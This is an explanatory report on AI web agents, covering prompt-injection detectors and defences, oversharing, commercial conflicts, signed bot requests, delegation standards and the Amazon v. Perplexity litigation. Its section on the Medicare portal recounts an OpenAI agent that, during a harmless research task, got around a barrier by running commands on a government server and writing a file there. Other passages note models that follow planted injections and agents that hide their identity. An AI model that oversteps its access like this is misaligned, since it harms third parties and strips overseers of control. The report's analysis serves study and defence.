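Chen and colleagues trained a small model to detect injections. On the code of web pages, it caught about 98 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.35 per cent of clean pages, while GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 per cent of clean pages. If an agent read 40 pages to plan a dinner, the small model would raise about one false alarm every two dinners, and GPT-6 Astra would raise about six per dinner. Few people would keep reading warnings that arrived that often. The small model did worse on accessibility trees, missing about 8 per cent of attacks. Some large models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but still followed it while carrying out a task. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser and benefits if people believe that agents can be protected.

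Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label when the agent summarises or rewrites the data. If the agent is about to write the data into a page with a different origin, SOPGuard pauses and prompts the user. It doesn't try to recognise attacks. SOPGuard removed every violation in the researchers' own tests and made tasks take only 2 to 6 per cent longer.

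But much of what people want agents to do requires moving data between sites. To plan Jane's trip, an agent might take dates from her calendar, a loyalty number from her email and a hotel address from a booking site. If SOPGuard asks her to approve each transfer, she may start approving them by habit, including one that an attacker arranged.

Giving the agent less access is a cruder defence, but it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Le Hegaret notes that whether an attack succeeds depends partly on the agent's authority. An agent that can't open Omar's inbox can't leak his email, although Omar then has to find the receipt himself.

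### Oversharing and consent

Agents also disclose data when nobody is attacking them. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a page contained a frame showing a page from another site. The researchers asked the agent to summarise what it saw and put the summary in a text box. The summary included private data from the framed page in every run. When the two sites were on separate pages and neither had any planted text, the agents leaked nothing.

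*SPILLage* (2026) found that agents on live websites overshare through clicks and filters as well as typed text. Suppose Jane asks for comfortable shoes and mentions that she is pregnant. The shop would learn this whether her agent typed it into a search box or ticked a maternity filter, but a check on the agent's written messages would miss the filter. When the researchers removed irrelevant details from requests by hand, agents completed up to 17.9 per cent more tasks, so in this case privacy and performance don't conflict.

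Le Hegaret warns that users may not meaningfully consent to what an agent does, including oversharing of this kind. When Jane fills in a form herself, she sees each field and can leave some empty. If she delegates the task, her one-sentence instruction doesn't cover most of those decisions. The traveller in the November flight trial approved a specific booking and price, which is good evidence of consent to the payment but no evidence of consent to whatever an agent might disclose while making the booking.

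### Whose interest the agent serves

An agent that resists every prompt injection can still work against its user if its maker earns money from somebody else. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed the official documentation of the main AI products as of May 2026 and found a cautious pattern of clearly labelled adverts. ChatGPT, for example, could show adverts below answers to users on the Free and Go plans. Commission is more troublesome than visible adverts, which users can discount, because it gives the company an interest in what the agent recommends.

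A company could also influence the choice without touching the ranking. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this in a simulation. Suppose Omar gives up on repairs and asks for a new dishwasher. The assistant asks how much he cares about noise, because the sponsored machine is the quietest. Omar truthfully answers that he prefers a quiet one. The assistant never asks about repair costs, which matter more to him. A separate program, with no information about sponsorship, then ranks the machines by his stated preferences and puts the sponsored one first. A label on adverts would not reveal this influence. The simulation shows that it can happen, but not that any company does it or that shoppers have lost money.

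*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the legal standard for trustees, under which a conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty even if it causes no harm. The paper is about companies' interest in keeping users engaged, but the reasoning fits commissions at least as well. It implies that testing recommendations for bias is not enough, because a company that corrects one biased answer still makes every later decision under the same conflict.

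That standard is hard to meet because somebody has to pay for assistants that are free to use. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) suggests that a general assistant should work for the buyer, even if that means telling them that nothing meets their requirements. Merchants would run separate sales agents that disclose their purpose and have access to verified product facts. The shop's content agent could then openly favour the shop while Omar's assistant worked for Omar. The assistant's maker would still be tempted to favour sellers unless it gave up commission, which adverts or subscriptions would have to replace.

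Sharing user data can also create a conflict of interest. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) cites research that found ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity shared consumer data with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising and analytics.

Publishers want agents to show users the adverts on their pages. *Towards an Agent-First Web* observes that agent makers gain nothing from doing so and that users would rather not see the adverts. It suggests either sharing the advertising revenue with agent makers or passing a law that requires agents to show a publisher's adverts in return for access, like the rules that require television distributors to carry certain channels. Such a law would be hard to reconcile with the W3C's duty of loyalty, because it would forbid agents from blocking adverts for their users, as browser advert blockers do now.

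### One signed request

An agent in Omar's browser sends the shop the same cookies as Omar does, from the same home connection. A criminal who has stolen his cookies can send nearly identical requests through somebody else's home connection. According to Pattison and colleagues, agents can also avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that used to give bots away.

Honest operators currently identify their bots by a name in each request or by publishing their network addresses. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain why neither works well. Any program can send any name, and addresses in a cloud data centre may have several layers of ownership and a history from earlier customers. Giving every website a shared password wouldn't scale. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and their September 2026 draft for the IETF describes a system called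 Web Bot Auth, in which agents sign their requests. A signed request from Omar's agent would work like this:

1. The company behind his assistant creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed place on its website, assistant.example.
2. Omar asks for a pump. The agent prepares a request for the product page and uses the private key to sign parts of it, including the shop's host name and the address of the company's site. It also includes an expiry time.
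3. The shop's server reads the company's address in the request, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later visits.
4. The server checks the signature with that key. The check fails if somebody has altered a signed part or used a different private key.
5. The shop applies its own policy to assistant.example. It can admit the agent, limit its rate of requests or block it.

The request itself has three extra lines, shown here with a shortened key and signature:

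```http
GET /parts/dw-450-pump HTTP/1.1
Host: parts.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
  created=1796472000;expires=1796472300;keyid="k7Qf";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:mZ4x:
```

A valid signature proves that somebody who holds a key published at assistant.example signed the request. It doesn't prove that the company is honest, or that Omar asked for anything. The signature in the example also covers only the minimum, so until it expires, anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a request for any other page of the same shop. An agent can prevent this by signing the page's path as well. To protect the contents of an order form, the agent also has to include and sign a digest, a short code computed from those contents. A shop that takes orders from agents should probably require both.

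A company that the shop blocks can set up a new address and start again. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because the protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

### Showing what the user permitted

Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to other systems, usually OAuth 2.0, which is behind most buttons that connect an app to an existing account. Once the user agrees, the service issues a limited token, like the one that lets Omar's assistant order parts but not change his delivery address. OpenID Connect adds a token with information about the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending both so that a user can formally delegate authority to an agent. Someone with several agents could also set the rules for all of them at once.

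*AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth was designed for a person who is present to consent and an app that connects directly to the service. But Omar may be asleep when his agent finds a pump, and the agent may hand the payment task to another agent. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to let the agent reuse Omar's own token, which makes it look like Omar, or give it a permanent key with broad permissions. Either way, the shop's records don't show who did what.

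*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) deals with longer chains by requiring that nobody can pass on more authority than they have. If $S_0$ is what Omar may do, $S_1$ what he allows his assistant and $S_2$ what the assistant allows a payment agent, then

$$S_0\supseteq S_1\supseteq S_2.$$

Omar might let his assistant spend up to €60 on parts this week, and the assistant might let the payment agent make one payment of €48 to this shop. The shop would check the whole chain of permissions before accepting the money, and Omar could revoke his permission at any time. Companies can't rely on such chains yet. *AI Identity* reports that security bodies regard the lack of a standard format for them as a serious obstacle to adoption.

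Pattison and colleagues also cite Chan and colleagues, who proposed identifiers for agents in 2024. An identifier could single out one agent among the thousands a company runs, whereas a Web Bot Auth signature identifies only the company. The shop could then block an agent that kept placing false orders without blocking assistant.example's other customers.

### Anonymous reading and rival agents

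Anyone can read the shop's pages today without giving a name. Meunier and Major accept that signatures reduce anonymity, and they advise operators who don't want to identify their agents to avoid the protocol. Those agents would lose access to any site that refuses unsigned ones. The draft gives sites no grounds for refusing, since it doesn't treat a missing signature as evidence about the sender, but it can't prevent them from doing so. Signatures also make it easy to shut out a competitor. A marketplace with its own shopping agent could block a rival's by adding one address to a list.

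Pattison and colleagues reply that an agent should be able to show it is authorised, without naming who authorised it, wherever a person could read anonymously. For example, an independent issuer could check that a real person authorised the agent and give the agent a token that doesn't contain the person's name. This would need another protocol, because Web Bot Auth doesn't cover anonymous authentication. It would also give the issuer some of a gatekeeper's power. People who run their own agents would need this protection most, because a key published on a personal website may identify its owner.

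The reply is weaker on competition, since an agent can hide Omar's name while the shop still sees which company made the agent. Pattison and colleagues address this with rules instead of technology. Sites would have to disclose which agents they restrict and why, and could restrict them only as far as a concrete risk requires. Protecting a competitive position would probably not count as a legitimate reason. Without such rules, identification would mostly help the sites. But a site that can't identify agents has to use broader defences, which also block honest agents.

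### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. No outside user had sent it there. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed government sites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's description of the task, which was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

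Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account. It read internal files and wrote a file of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records. The company's first email to Services Australia also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement in late September listed credentials among the things the model retrieved.

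The agent met a barrier during a harmless task and went around it, without anyone having planted an instruction for it. Under Pattison and colleagues' principle of delegation, an agent may do what its principal is entitled to do, and OpenAI had no right to run commands on that server. OpenAI seems fairly clearly responsible, because it built the model, set the task, and gave the model live internet access without the full safeguards of its public products. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, which is sensible advice but doesn't excuse the breach.

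If a member of the public had given a commercial agent the same task, blame would be harder to assign. She couldn't have foreseen that a question about skin medicines would lead to a break-in. The agent's maker wouldn't have chosen the task, but it would have decided on the agent's safeguards, so it should arguably still bear most of the responsibility.

A signed request wouldn't have prevented the breach. It could have shown Services Australia whom to contact, but only if somebody there had noticed the breach, and Kwon agreed that the agency might never have done so by itself. OpenAI had a record of it by 12 August but didn't email the agency until 10 September, when it wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company waited because it wanted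 to give a full account. The company has since cut off live internet access in those research environments and gives its models stored copies of pages instead.

The Australian government is considering a duty to report such incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome such a duty. For breaches like this one, it would probably help more than better identification, because the company that runs an agent may have the only record of what the agent did.

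## May a website refuse a user's agent?

Some agents, unlike the one that broke into the Medicare portal, access only what their users are allowed to access, but do so against the site owner's wishes. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the first major American case of this kind, concerns an agent that shops inside its user's own Amazon account. Amazon has so far failed to block the agent through the courts, but no court has ordered Amazon to allow it.

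### The suit over Comet

Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for something from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not permit Perplexity's AI products in its store, and it repeated this after the release.

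Amazon's main complaint was that Comet hid the fact that it was an agent. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site. Comet worked inside customers' accounts without identifying itself, so Amazon couldn't distinguish it from a person. If Comet had identified itself, Amazon could have blocked it. The companies still disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed Comet's identification after Amazon first blocked it.

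In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) also argued that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. It objected that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon sued four days later. In its complaint, it compared Perplexity to an intruder who uses code instead of a lockpick, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*.

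The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond its authorised access, and obtained information by doing so. It also has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. She had indicated at the hearing that the decision was close. She did not treat the user's consent as enough. In her order, which Courthouse News quotes, she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon".

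Her order was short, and the legal commentary *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes a description of it as a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. The order had little practical effect because Chesney delayed it for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, then suspended it until the appeal was over.

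### The law before AI agents

Chesney had no precedent about AI agents, but courts had been ruling on other programs that access websites automatically for a quarter-century. Pattison and colleagues discuss most of the cases below in their paper on the agentic web.

| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) | The crawler of a site that combined auction listings produced about 1.5 per cent of eBay's daily traffic | The court barred the crawler, treating it as a trespass on eBay's property |
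| *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) | A former employee sent mass emails to Intel's staff | No trespass, because the emails had not damaged or impaired Intel's servers |
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) | A site that combined social networks kept using Facebook, with its users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop | A violation of the CFAA |
| *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) | A police officer searched a database for a forbidden purpose, though he was allowed to use the database | No violation, because he had not entered any part of the computer that was closed to him |
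| *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) | A company scraped public profiles | Reading public pages is not access "without authorization", but LinkedIn could ban scraping in its terms |

*hiQ* protects software that reads public pages, which doesn't help an agent that has to log in to buy something. *Power Ventures* was the precedent most dangerous to Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that *Power Ventures* lets a platform revoke a company's access even if users have voluntarily shared their passwords with that company. Chesney's ruling was the first to apply this approach to an AI agent.

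### Who "accesses" the site?

Three judges heard Perplexity's appeal in June. Stockopedia reports that one of them, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said. Another, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August they vacated the injunction. The third judge, Milan Smith, wrote the opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). Its reasoning on access has four steps:

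1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a protected computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that breaks the law.
2. Under *Van Buren*, to access a computer is to enter it, or to enter a part of it such as a folder or database.
3. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The browser on the user's computer requests the page, and the Assistant analyses what the browser has already displayed. The judges took this description from a brief in support of Perplexity, EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined.
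4. Perplexity might still have entered through its tool. On the evidence so far, it hadn't. The user entered, with the Assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entry by Perplexity.

The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so the judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

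Smith wrote that *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter because the judges in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on whether it had authorisation. Perplexity's preferred precedent, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, did not fit well either. It involved a browser extension that passively recorded data Facebook had already sent to users, whereas the Assistant navigates the site.

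The fourth step is the weakest. If someone at Perplexity steered Omar's browser remotely, click by click, most people would think that person had entered the shop, even though every request came from Omar's computer. The Assistant similarly depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Smith left room for this objection by not deciding whether, on different facts, Perplexity could control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself gained entry.

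The third step makes the outcome depend on where the agent's browser runs. Some agents operate a browser in the AI company's data centre, so the company's computers do communicate directly with the shop's. Omar might hardly notice whether the browser ran there or on his laptop, but the ruling clearly covers only a browser on his laptop.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon warned in its declarations that the Assistant "may" not choose the best price or delivery method. The judges doubted that users would blame Amazon for the shortcomings of an agent they had chosen. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon's. Smith wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

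When the judges ruled against Amazon's injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent, they decided that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence then available. They wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes further than the opinion by concluding that Amazon cannot use federal or Californian computer-crime laws against agents that run on a shopper's own machine.

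### Terms, trespass and blocking

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes as relying on contract law. Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The judges limited their decision to the facts before them, so new facts about how Comet works could change the result.

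Contract is a promising route for Amazon because Smith wrote in a footnote that the ruling doesn't stop the company from regulating access through its terms of service. Those terms bind Amazon's customers more obviously than they bind Perplexity. Amazon could close the accounts of customers who use Comet, much as X's head of product, Nikita Bier, threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access. But Amazon has good reason not to punish people who are trying to buy from it. It might instead sue Perplexity for inducing customers to break their agreements, since the judges expressly left tort claims open.

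A trespass claim looks harder to win. After *Hamidi*, a site in California has to show that the visitor damaged or impaired its computers, and an agent that orders one drain pump does neither. Large numbers of agents could do so, since platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query may cause 20 times as much traffic as a person. But if the user counts as the visitor, as the August ruling suggests, a court may be reluctant to hold Perplexity responsible for the combined traffic of thousands of users.

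A website can also block an agent by technical means without suing, and nothing in the ruling prevents this. Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before filing the amended complaint. Users saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating the terms Amazon's customers had agreed to. Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Constantin reports that Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, sees the block as part of a wider fight over who will control the relationship with customers when agents do the buying.

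It is still unclear whether an agent may evade such a block. The judges' ruling moves the problem from the agent's maker to its user. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user needs authorisation, and Amazon has told its customers not to use undeclared agents. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to make such customers criminals, but they never ruled on authorisation, and *Power Ventures* still stands.

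### Delegation, transparency and proportional restriction

In a paper published in July 2026, three weeks before the ruling, Pattison and colleagues ask what the law should allow. They describe an emerging standard, in Chesney's injunction, that requires an agent to have authorisation from both the user and the platform. The injunction is no longer in force, but the Ninth Circuit hasn't rejected the standard. The paper's proposal to restrict platforms' use of blocking and contract terms matters more now in one respect, because a platform that can't easily sue an agent's maker for hacking has more reason to rely on these practices.

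They propose three principles:

- Delegation: users who are entitled to a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent they have authorised.
- Transparency: platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should identify themselves and show who authorised them.
- Proportional restriction: a platform should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means available.

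A restriction is proportional only if it is likely to achieve its aim, no milder measure would achieve the same aim, and its costs don't outweigh its benefits. Server load, fraud, privacy and safety can justify a restriction, as can the wish to keep a support group for people only. Evidence of harm may come from past incidents or safety tests, so a platform doesn't have to wait for an agent to do damage before restricting it.

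In the Amazon case, Perplexity breached the transparency principle by not identifying its agent. Amazon's terms keep even agents that identify themselves out of customers' accounts, which breaches the delegation principle unless Amazon can show that no milder restriction would work. Agents' makers will have little reason to be transparent until platforms also accept delegation, because an agent that identifies itself under terms like Amazon's makes itself easy to block.

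The argument for delegation starts from the ordinary idea that a person who acts for somebody else exercises a right the other person already has. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient. Anyone who blocks the relative also blocks the patient. But the relative acts because the patient can't, whereas Omar could buy the pump himself. The comparison is stronger for a user whose disability makes the shop's pages hard to use.

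It also assumes that Omar's right comes with no conditions on how he uses it. A concert ticket may be valid only for the person named on it, and Amazon would reply that it likewise admits customers only if they shop themselves or use approved software. The dispute is over whether a platform should be free to impose that condition, so the idea of delegation cannot settle it alone.

Pattison and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They concede that platforms may stop people from lending their accounts to friends. They argue that a friend gets something he would otherwise have paid for, whereas an AI agent gets no private benefit and would never have been a customer. This is true of the software but less clearly so of the company behind it, which may earn subscription fees, collect data or take commission. Amazon also has its own shopping agents, so Perplexity is a rival in this market.

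### Is an agent like a browser?

Pattison and colleagues compare an agent to the user's choice of browser to remove the remaining doubt. Perplexity made a similar argument in court, comparing Comet to Safari filling in an address and card details at checkout.

The analogy works well for much of what an agent does. Comet is a browser that runs on the user's machine and sends requests when the user wants something. Like a screen reader, it changes how a person uses a page without asking the site's owner. Pattison and colleagues point out that the law has long protected tools of this kind.

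A browser displays pages, but an agent also makes choices. If Omar clicks the wrong pump in Safari, the mistake is his, but if his agent clicks it, the shop may receive a return that neither he nor the shop caused. An agent can also follow instructions planted on a page, and it may send images of his account to another company. These differences give a site reasons for caution that it doesn't have with Safari, though they don't justify excluding every agent. Smith acknowledged that the Assistant does more than collect data passively, but he decided the case on the meaning of "access", not on the comparison with a browser.

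Letting people choose their software also doesn't oblige sites to work with it. Users may legally install almost any browser, but a bank can refuse one that it considers unsafe. The browser analogy therefore supports a presumption in favour of agents that a site could overcome with evidence. Pattison and colleagues' third principle requires just that, so they don't need the stronger claim that an agent is simply another browser.

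### Advertising as a reason to refuse

Pattison and colleagues apply the same reasoning to adverts. People may legally use ad blockers, and an agent that ignores adverts has the same effect. They conclude that protecting advertising revenue "may also turn out to be" an illegitimate reason for blocking agents.

A website doesn't have to admit agents just because ad blockers are legal. A reader may block adverts, but a newspaper may also refuse to show an article until the reader turns the blocker off. If agents are equivalent to ad blockers, a site shouldn't be able to sue people for using agents, but it should still be free to turn the agents away.

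An agent can also cost a publisher more than an ad blocker does. Someone who blocks ads still reads the newspaper's own page and may like it enough to subscribe, but someone who sees only an agent's summary is less likely to do so.

Pattison and colleagues reply that large platforms' complaints about lost adverts are unconvincing, because those platforms have taken revenue from publishers by showing the publishers' content. This is a fair reply to a search engine or a social network, but it doesn't apply to a small recipe site. Pattison and colleagues also expect licences and small payments by agents to replace advertising, although few publishers have earned much that way so far.

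Their third principle allows restrictions based on cost, so it gives such sites more grounds to refuse agents than the discussion of adverts suggests. A recipe site could argue that it pays to serve each agent and gets nothing back. The rule would be clearer if it distinguished between a platform that wants to protect its profits from competition and a publisher that can't afford to serve agents for free. Such a publisher could have a right to refuse agents that don't pay.

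### The platforms' case

Amazon presents its position as ordinary courtesy between businesses, and its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a company that advertises purchases from other businesses as part of its own product. It fits less well if the agent is like a person Omar sends to collect his dinner, since few restaurants would demand to approve that person first. Shopping agents resemble both, which may be why the judges found it so difficult to choose an analogy.

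Security is a better argument for refusal. A platform has to detect stolen accounts, and an agent that imitates a person makes that harder even if its user is honest. If customers lose money because an agent leaked their passwords, some will blame the platform. Milder measures than refusal, such as requiring signed requests or asking the customer to confirm a payment, may deal with much of this. But they work only if agents cooperate. Comet did not identify itself, and according to Amazon, neither did Muse.

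Other objections are commercial. In comments to *Business Insider* that Constantin cites, Amazon complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and so show people products without taking their shopping history into account. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* lists what the company stands to lose: its direct relationship with shoppers, its advertising business and its control of the data that drives sales. Under the third principle, these would mostly be bad reasons to block an agent. They still matter for investment. Amazon paid for its warehouses, reviews and recommendations partly because it expected to profit from customers who came to its pages, and platforms may build less if agents take some of that profit.

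Platforms also argue that they own their computers and need not help competitors. American competition law largely supports this position. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to aid their rivals. Pattison and colleagues accept this, so they want new legislation. They think existing consumer law could apply to a platform that blocks agents secretly, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against practices that mislead customers. Amazon told Muse users about the block, so such a claim against it would probably fail.

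### When blocking is efficient

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats the dispute as an economic question about who should control whether a user may operate an account through an agent. Its "delegation right" is deliberately narrow. The user can withdraw the delegation at any time, and the agent acts in the user's name and may do only what the user may already do. The right does not cover scraping, defeating CAPTCHAs or demanding a special interface.

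Their model has a user, an agent's maker and a platform. Each first invests in something whose value depends on the other two. The user might set out preferences, the maker might adapt the agent to the site, and the platform might improve its fraud detection. No contract can cover all these efforts in advance, so the three bargain over the benefits afterwards. Each receives its Shapley value, the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join:

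$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{six orders}}\left[v(B_i\cup\{i\})-v(B_i)\right]$$

Here $B_i$ is the group that joined before party $i$, and $v$ is the benefit that a group can produce by itself.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rules affect investment. Suppose shopping by hand produces a benefit of 4 euros per customer, and shopping with an agent produces 10. If the platform may block the agent, the user and the agent's maker can produce nothing without the platform's consent. If the user has a right to delegate, the two of them can produce 6 euros even when the platform refuses to cooperate. No other combination of user, platform and agent's maker produces any benefit.

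| Share per customer | Platform may block | User may delegate |
|---|---|---|
| User | 4 euros | 5 euros |
| Agent's maker | 2 euros | 3 euros |
| Platform | 4 euros | 2 euros |

When the platform may block, the agent's maker adds 6 euros if it joins last, which happens in two of the six orders, and nothing otherwise. Its share is the average over all six, 12/6 = 2 euros. If adapting the agent to the site costs 2.50 euros per customer, the maker won't do it, although the agent would add 6 euros of benefit. Economists call this hold-up, where a party invests too little because it expects others to take much of the return. With a right to delegate, the maker expects 3 euros and goes ahead.

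A right to delegate has a cost too. If the agent causes harm $h$ to other people, for instance by leaking their messages, the net gain from it is

$$6-2.50-h.$$

Blocking is efficient when the harm $h$ exceeds 3.50 euros and nobody can reduce it cheaply enough. But if a 0.40-euro safeguard would prevent the harm, blocking wastes most of the gain. An unconditional right of access doesn't lead to the best result either, because the agent's maker has little reason to pay for a safeguard that protects strangers.

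Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation. A platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met verifiable standards for authorisation, security, data use and request rate, but it could still refuse any other agent. In the example, the maker would spend 2.90 euros in total to earn 3, so it would still invest and the safeguard would be in place.

The model supports delegation where the agent creates most of the value, as in comparing products, and blocking where an agent could harm people who never agreed to it. Zhang and Xu's example of such harm is the dispute between WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and Doubao, an AI assistant. An agent in a user's messaging account reads messages from friends who have not authorised it. On this reasoning, Amazon has a weaker case for a general ban than WeChat.

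These results depend on assumptions that may not hold. No user bargains with Amazon over the benefits of an agent. The newest agents can often operate ordinary pages without special adaptation, which makes the hold-up problem less serious because their makers have less to lose at any one site. Certification requires someone to set standards and check that agents meet them. If the platform did this, it could reject rivals as before, and if checks were expensive, only large companies could afford to certify an agent. Zhang and Xu's simulations use values chosen to illustrate the mechanism, so they do not estimate how much real platforms or users would gain.

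Since August, American law has not exactly matched any of the model's regimes. Amazon may block Comet, but it can't easily use the CFAA if Perplexity finds a way around the block. Zhang and Xu count such workarounds as part of the bargaining power of users and agent makers. The workarounds cost both companies money, because Perplexity has to evade detection and Amazon has to improve it.

### Proposals in Congress and rules in Europe

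On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act (AI AGENT Act), which would address agents directly. The title suggests rules against discrimination by gatekeepers, the large platforms that control access to customers. Pattison and colleagues describe their own work as very close to the draft. The draft has no legal force.

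Warner's earlier ACCESS Act, from 2025, aims to let people move their data between platforms and make platforms work together. Pattison and colleagues see it as a possible companion to rules on agents. They think Democrats might support such rules to limit platforms' economic power, and Republicans to limit platforms' influence over opinion. They expect the transparency rules to be the easiest to pass. These would set common standards for identifying agents and require platforms to disclose restrictions. Under a law that went no further, Omar could find out which shops refuse his agent, but the shops wouldn't have to let it in.

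The European Union has several laws on access to platforms and data, including the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Markets Act and the Data Act. Zhang and Xu argue that these laws mainly help people move data out of a service or connect one system with another. Using an account through an agent is different, because the data may never leave the service. A platform could meet a duty to make data portable by letting a customer download their order history, and still refuse to let the customer's agent place the next order.

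## Is the web moving from open pages to closed ecosystems?

A shop that turns away Omar's agent may still let Omar read every page himself, so it is open in one sense and closed in another. Arguments about a closed web usually concern one of three changes:

- Withdrawn pages: material that anyone could read now needs a login, a payment or proof that the visitor is a person.
- Site-run answers: outside software can no longer read a site's material directly, and gets only what the site's own agent or functions return.
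- Few assistants: most people reach everything through a handful of assistants, whose makers choose which services to deal with.

The web can close in one of these ways while it opens in another.

| Case | Pages | Answers | Assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adyen's technical documentation | Open, with a full copy to download | Agents read the text itself | Any |
| A newspaper with a paywall | Closed to non-subscribers | A subscriber's agent reads the article | Any that the newspaper doesn't block |
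| The simulated web in *AgentWebBench* | Closed | Each site's own agent answers | Any |
| A coffee chain's mini-program in WeChat | Closed outside WeChat | The chain chooses its functions | WeChat's own, for placing orders |

Adyen made its documentation easier to read because agents were already reading it. AI bots made 11.6 per cent of the more than 10 million requests to the site, according to Salkever, and most of the generative-AI traffic came from assistants helping developers write code. Adyen presumably gains when those developers follow its instructions correctly.

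In June 2026 Tencent, which owns WeChat, began testing an assistant that orders from other companies' services inside the app. This made those services easier for software to use, but the software belonged to Tencent.

### Pages behind logins

In *AgentWebBench*, Zhong and colleagues argue that content providers have less incentive to expose raw data as agents take over reading from people. They say providers increasingly restrict direct access and offer APIs or interfaces for agents instead. Lawsuits over training data give providers another reason to keep control. The benchmark is built on this argument but doesn't test it. The argument is plausible for publishers that depend on advertising.

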